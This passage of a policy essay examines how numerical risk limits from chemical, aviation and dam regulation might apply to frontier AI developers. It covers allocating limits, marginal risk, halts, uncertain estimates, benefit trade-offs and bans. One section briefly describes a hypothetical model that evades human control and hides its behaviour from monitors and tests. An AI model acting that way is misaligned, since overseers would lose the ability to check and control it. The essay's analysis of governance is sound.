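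A regulator could instead divide one world limit among the five developers. Each would be allowed a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year at 1,000 deaths and 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ a year at 8 billion. If each also causes a fifth of the risk, each exceeds its share by the same factor as the industry exceeds the world limit. But equal shares might be unfair to a company that serves half the world's users. Shares could be based on computing power or use, much as Jongejan proposed to divide a national limit among transport routes. This would give the largest developers the largest allowances and leave little for newcomers.

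Each choice of unit creates its own loophole. A limit for each model gives a company another allowance with every release, so it could divide a general-purpose model into ten specialised ones. With a limit for each company, developers could gain allowances by setting up subsidiaries. California's law guards against similar tricks in its rules on who must comply, which combine the revenue of affiliated companies and count the computing power used for later modifications of a model as well as for its original training.

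The unit of time needs the same care. Koessler and colleagues mention an American aviation standard under which failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For an aircraft that never stopped flying, that is 8.8 in a million a year. Applying "one in a billion" per year instead of per flight-hour would make the limit 8,760 times stricter. The period covered also matters. A terrorist group could need several years to turn a model's advice into a weapon, so a calculation that covers only the first 12 months after a release would leave the attack out.

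Regulators would also have to divide the limit among types of danger. For rocket launches, American regulators once had separate limits for explosive debris, toxic releases and blast, each 30 in a million. They replaced these with one combined limit of 100 in a million, about the same total. OpenAI's governance framework has four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Giving each category the full limit would quadruple the total allowed risk. If five companies shared one world limit equally, and each divided its share equally among the four categories, each category at each company would get a twentieth of the limit. At 8 billion deaths, a twentieth of the limit on the British line is 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year.

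### When every developer's contribution is zero

Dividing a limit among developers requires knowing how much of the risk each one causes, which is often impossible for AI. Suppose five companies sell models that are equally good at helping someone build a weapon, and terrorists with access to any of them would carry out one attack every 100 years on average. If one company withdrew its model, the terrorists would use another, and attacks would be just as frequent. Each company could therefore truthfully say that it adds nothing to the risk, even though the attacks would not happen without the five models.

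Developers and regulators often want to measure marginal risk, the increase in risk that a particular model causes. Koessler and colleagues consider this sensible where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, but point out that there is no agreed baseline. A company might compare its model with a world without AI, with models already on sale, or with those it expects from competitors. They warn that under the last option, every company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

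One solution is to fix the comparison at a date before the danger arose. OpenAI does this in its second tier for biological and chemical weapons, comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021. California's law similarly lets a developer leave out the risk from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, provided the other source is not an AI model of the same general kind. In the example, all five companies would then be responsible for the attack. The regulator would still have to divide the responsibility among them, because counting the full risk against each company would count the same attack five times.

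Each company's contribution to the risk of loss of control may be easier to separate, because a particular system would have to escape. But one company's decisions can still affect the others. If a developer pauses and its customers and engineers move to a less careful competitor, its own risk falls while the world's rises. Under a limit on each company, this would count as an improvement, just as the hypothetical depot's change in loading did under the Dutch line even though it increased expected deaths.

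### Whether the gap justifies a halt

A regulator who treated every risk above the extended British line as intolerable would have to stop developers from building any AI that could end humanity until they had reduced the risk by a factor of 110 million. No ordinary safety measure reduces risk by that much, so the halt could last indefinitely.

The extended line is a weak basis for that conclusion, because the British limit comes from the risk ministers were willing to tolerate beside the Thames, and they were not thinking about a technology that could affect everyone.

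Other grounds for a halt do not depend on the line. At the illustrative 1 per cent over 75 years, AI would cause about 1.1 million expected deaths a year, and each person's risk would be above HSE's upper limit. If each death is counted equally and valued at HSE's £1.65 million, removing the risk for one year would be worth about £1.8 trillion. A halt that cost the world less than that per year would be worthwhile, even without counting future generations. Poorer countries would use a lower value per death, which would reduce the figure. Under British practice, however, the cost could be well above the benefit before it counted as grossly disproportionate.

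This argument depends on the 1 per cent figure. At 0.1 per cent over 75 years, each person's yearly risk would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. That falls between HSE's two limits, so developers could continue if they met the ALARP test. A one-year halt would be worth about £180 billion.

The £1.8 trillion is the value of stopping everyone whose work contributes to the danger. If only one of five developers stopped, the risk might fall by a fifth, stay the same or rise, depending on what the other four did. Some AI may also reduce other risks, for example by helping scientists develop vaccines, and a halt that covered such uses would lose those benefits.

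Developers already accept a conditional form of the argument. OpenAI's policy is not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, the company went further, writing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much evidence a developer needs before it may continue, and who checks that evidence.

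### Whether the estimates can bear the weight

Critics of numerical limits can object that nobody knows the probabilities well enough to compare them with a line. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration. These are the structured arguments that aviation and nuclear engineers use, and OpenAI acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those fields, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

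How damaging this is depends on the death toll. Suppose an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction. The illustrative frequency of disasters with 1,000 deaths is 300 times the British limit, so the true frequency could be within the limit. At 8 billion deaths, the frequency would still be 110,000 times the extended limit even if the estimate were 1,000 times too high. The estimate is therefore good enough to show that AI has not met the extended limit, but a regulator learns very little from this result, because almost any estimate above zero would lead to it.

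The test cannot separate careful developers from reckless ones. Suppose a careful developer has a one in 10 million chance of causing extinction each year and a reckless one has a one in 10,000 chance. Both fail, exceeding the extended British limit by factors of 80,000 and 80 million, although the reckless developer is 1,000 times more dangerous. A regulator who recorded only whether they passed would give neither a reason to improve. Only the careful developer would meet the individual limit of 10⁻⁶ a year.

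Rough estimates are therefore more useful for comparing one developer with another, or the same developer before and after a safety measure. An analyst may not know whether the chance of an accident is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, but can still have good reason to think that a second, independent monitor halves it.

Developers would still have an incentive to produce low numbers. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the path to a disaster into steps and giving each to a different assessor, so that no assessor would know the final result. For a biological attack, separate experts could estimate how much a model helps with having the idea, acquiring the organism, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. But this would not remove a bias that the assessors share. If each of five assessors estimated half the true probability of a step, the combined estimate would be 1/32 of the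 true probability.

### Weighing the benefits

A criterion line does not account for an activity's benefits. For chemical plants this is usually tolerable, because one plant's products are rarely worth the lives of a town, and another site can often make them. AI might bring much larger benefits. Koessler and colleagues suggest that it may not be comparable to any other industry in this respect, in which case regulators could not copy another industry's limit and would have to weigh harms against benefits directly.

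Maritime regulators took aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths, using company revenue to measure the benefits, and applied it to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this method would work for AI, because a scientific discovery can be worth far more to society than a company earns from it.

The economist Charles Jones took up the trade-off in 2024, setting economic growth against existential risk. A simplified model of this kind shows how much depends on the value of extra income. Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity in each year that it runs. Society can run it for T years, then switch it off and keep the higher income. Suppose also that a year of life at today's income is worth six times that income. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, the value of running AI for T years is

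e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T)

The first factor is the chance that humanity survives, and the second is the wellbeing of a survivor. The product is highest at T = 40. If the benefits of income level off, so that wellbeing can never exceed 7, the second factor becomes 7 − e^(−0.1T), and society should stop much sooner.

| | Every doubling of income adds the same | Benefits level off |
|---|---|---|
| Best time to stop | after 40 years | after 4.5 years |
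| Income when AI stops | 55 times today's | 1.6 times today's |
| Chance of extinction | 33% | 4.4% |

Neither version of the model recommends starting if the yearly risk is above about 1.7 per cent. The yearly risk in the earlier illustration, 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, is 110 million times the extended British limit, but even the cautious version recommends running AI for 47 years at that risk and accepting a 0.6 per cent chance of extinction. The results differ so much because the line leaves out benefits, while the model assumes that they are enormous and certain.

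The model also omits other options, such as slower development. If slower development brought the same growth ten years later with a tenth of the yearly risk, the final value in the cautious version would rise from 6.08 to 6.75, compared with 6 for never using AI. Most of the gain from AI would then come from waiting for it to become safer. The model also treats humanity as a single person, so it cannot represent the objection that developers and their customers may get most of the income while everyone bears the risk, including people who never agreed to it.

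Extra weight for large disasters can distort this comparison in a company's favor. Suppose a company claims that its lead over less careful rivals reduces the chance of extinction by one in a billion. If all deaths count equally, that reduction is worth eight lives. If the regulator squares death tolls, it is worth 64 billion single deaths, enough to excuse almost any harm that the company's products do now. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies already use speculative existential risks and a supposed arms race with China to justify weaker safety standards. An exponent of 2 would let them do so by claiming even a tiny, untestable reduction in extinction risk.

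### A ban or a review at the top of the scale

Regulators of plants and dams do not rely on a sloping line alone for their largest accidents, and AI regulators may have even less reason to do so. A ban on anything that could kill more than 1,000 people, as in Flanders, would cover almost every general-purpose model if regulators counted every way a model might contribute to a disaster. Like the Flemish rule, it would also give developers no credit for safeguards.

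A ban could apply to particular capabilities instead. OpenAI's highest tier for loss of control describes a model that outperforms the best human experts at most complex projects and can act on its own for long periods, while monitoring can't reliably show whether it is evading human control. A regulator could forbid developers to build or run such a model. But a model that can hide its behaviour from monitors may also hide it from the tests that enforce the ban. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because the company couldn't rule out that it had. A ban would need the same rule, so the developer would have to show that the model lacks the capability.

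Such a ban is easiest to defend when a narrower or less autonomous system could provide most of the same benefit, because society then gives up little by forbidding the dangerous version. If no such alternative exists, a special review like the one for dams makes more sense.

In September 2026, American senators were considering a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI developers and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bill would also override state AI laws, so it could replace California's definition of catastrophic risk with a different one.

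A reviewer with that power could use numbers without depending on a line that nobody can verify. They could ask several independent teams to estimate each person's yearly risk of dying from a model, then compare the highest estimate with HSE's limits of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶. The developer would need an exceptional reason to continue if the estimate was above 10⁻⁴, and would have to show that no reasonably practicable safeguard was missing if it was between the two limits. The reviewer would consider the loss of future generations separately, since neither the individual limit nor an exponent measures it. A limit on expected deaths could be the main criterion for disasters that kill between 50 and several thousand people, because there is more evidence about them from real attacks and accidents.

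Such a review would also change who decides whether a risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on this, and outside experts contribute where the company thinks it appropriate. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Starr's view that in a democracy, a technologist's role ends with calculating the risk. Koessler and colleagues are more willing to let companies experiment with their own limits, but agree that regulators are the most legitimate people to set limits.
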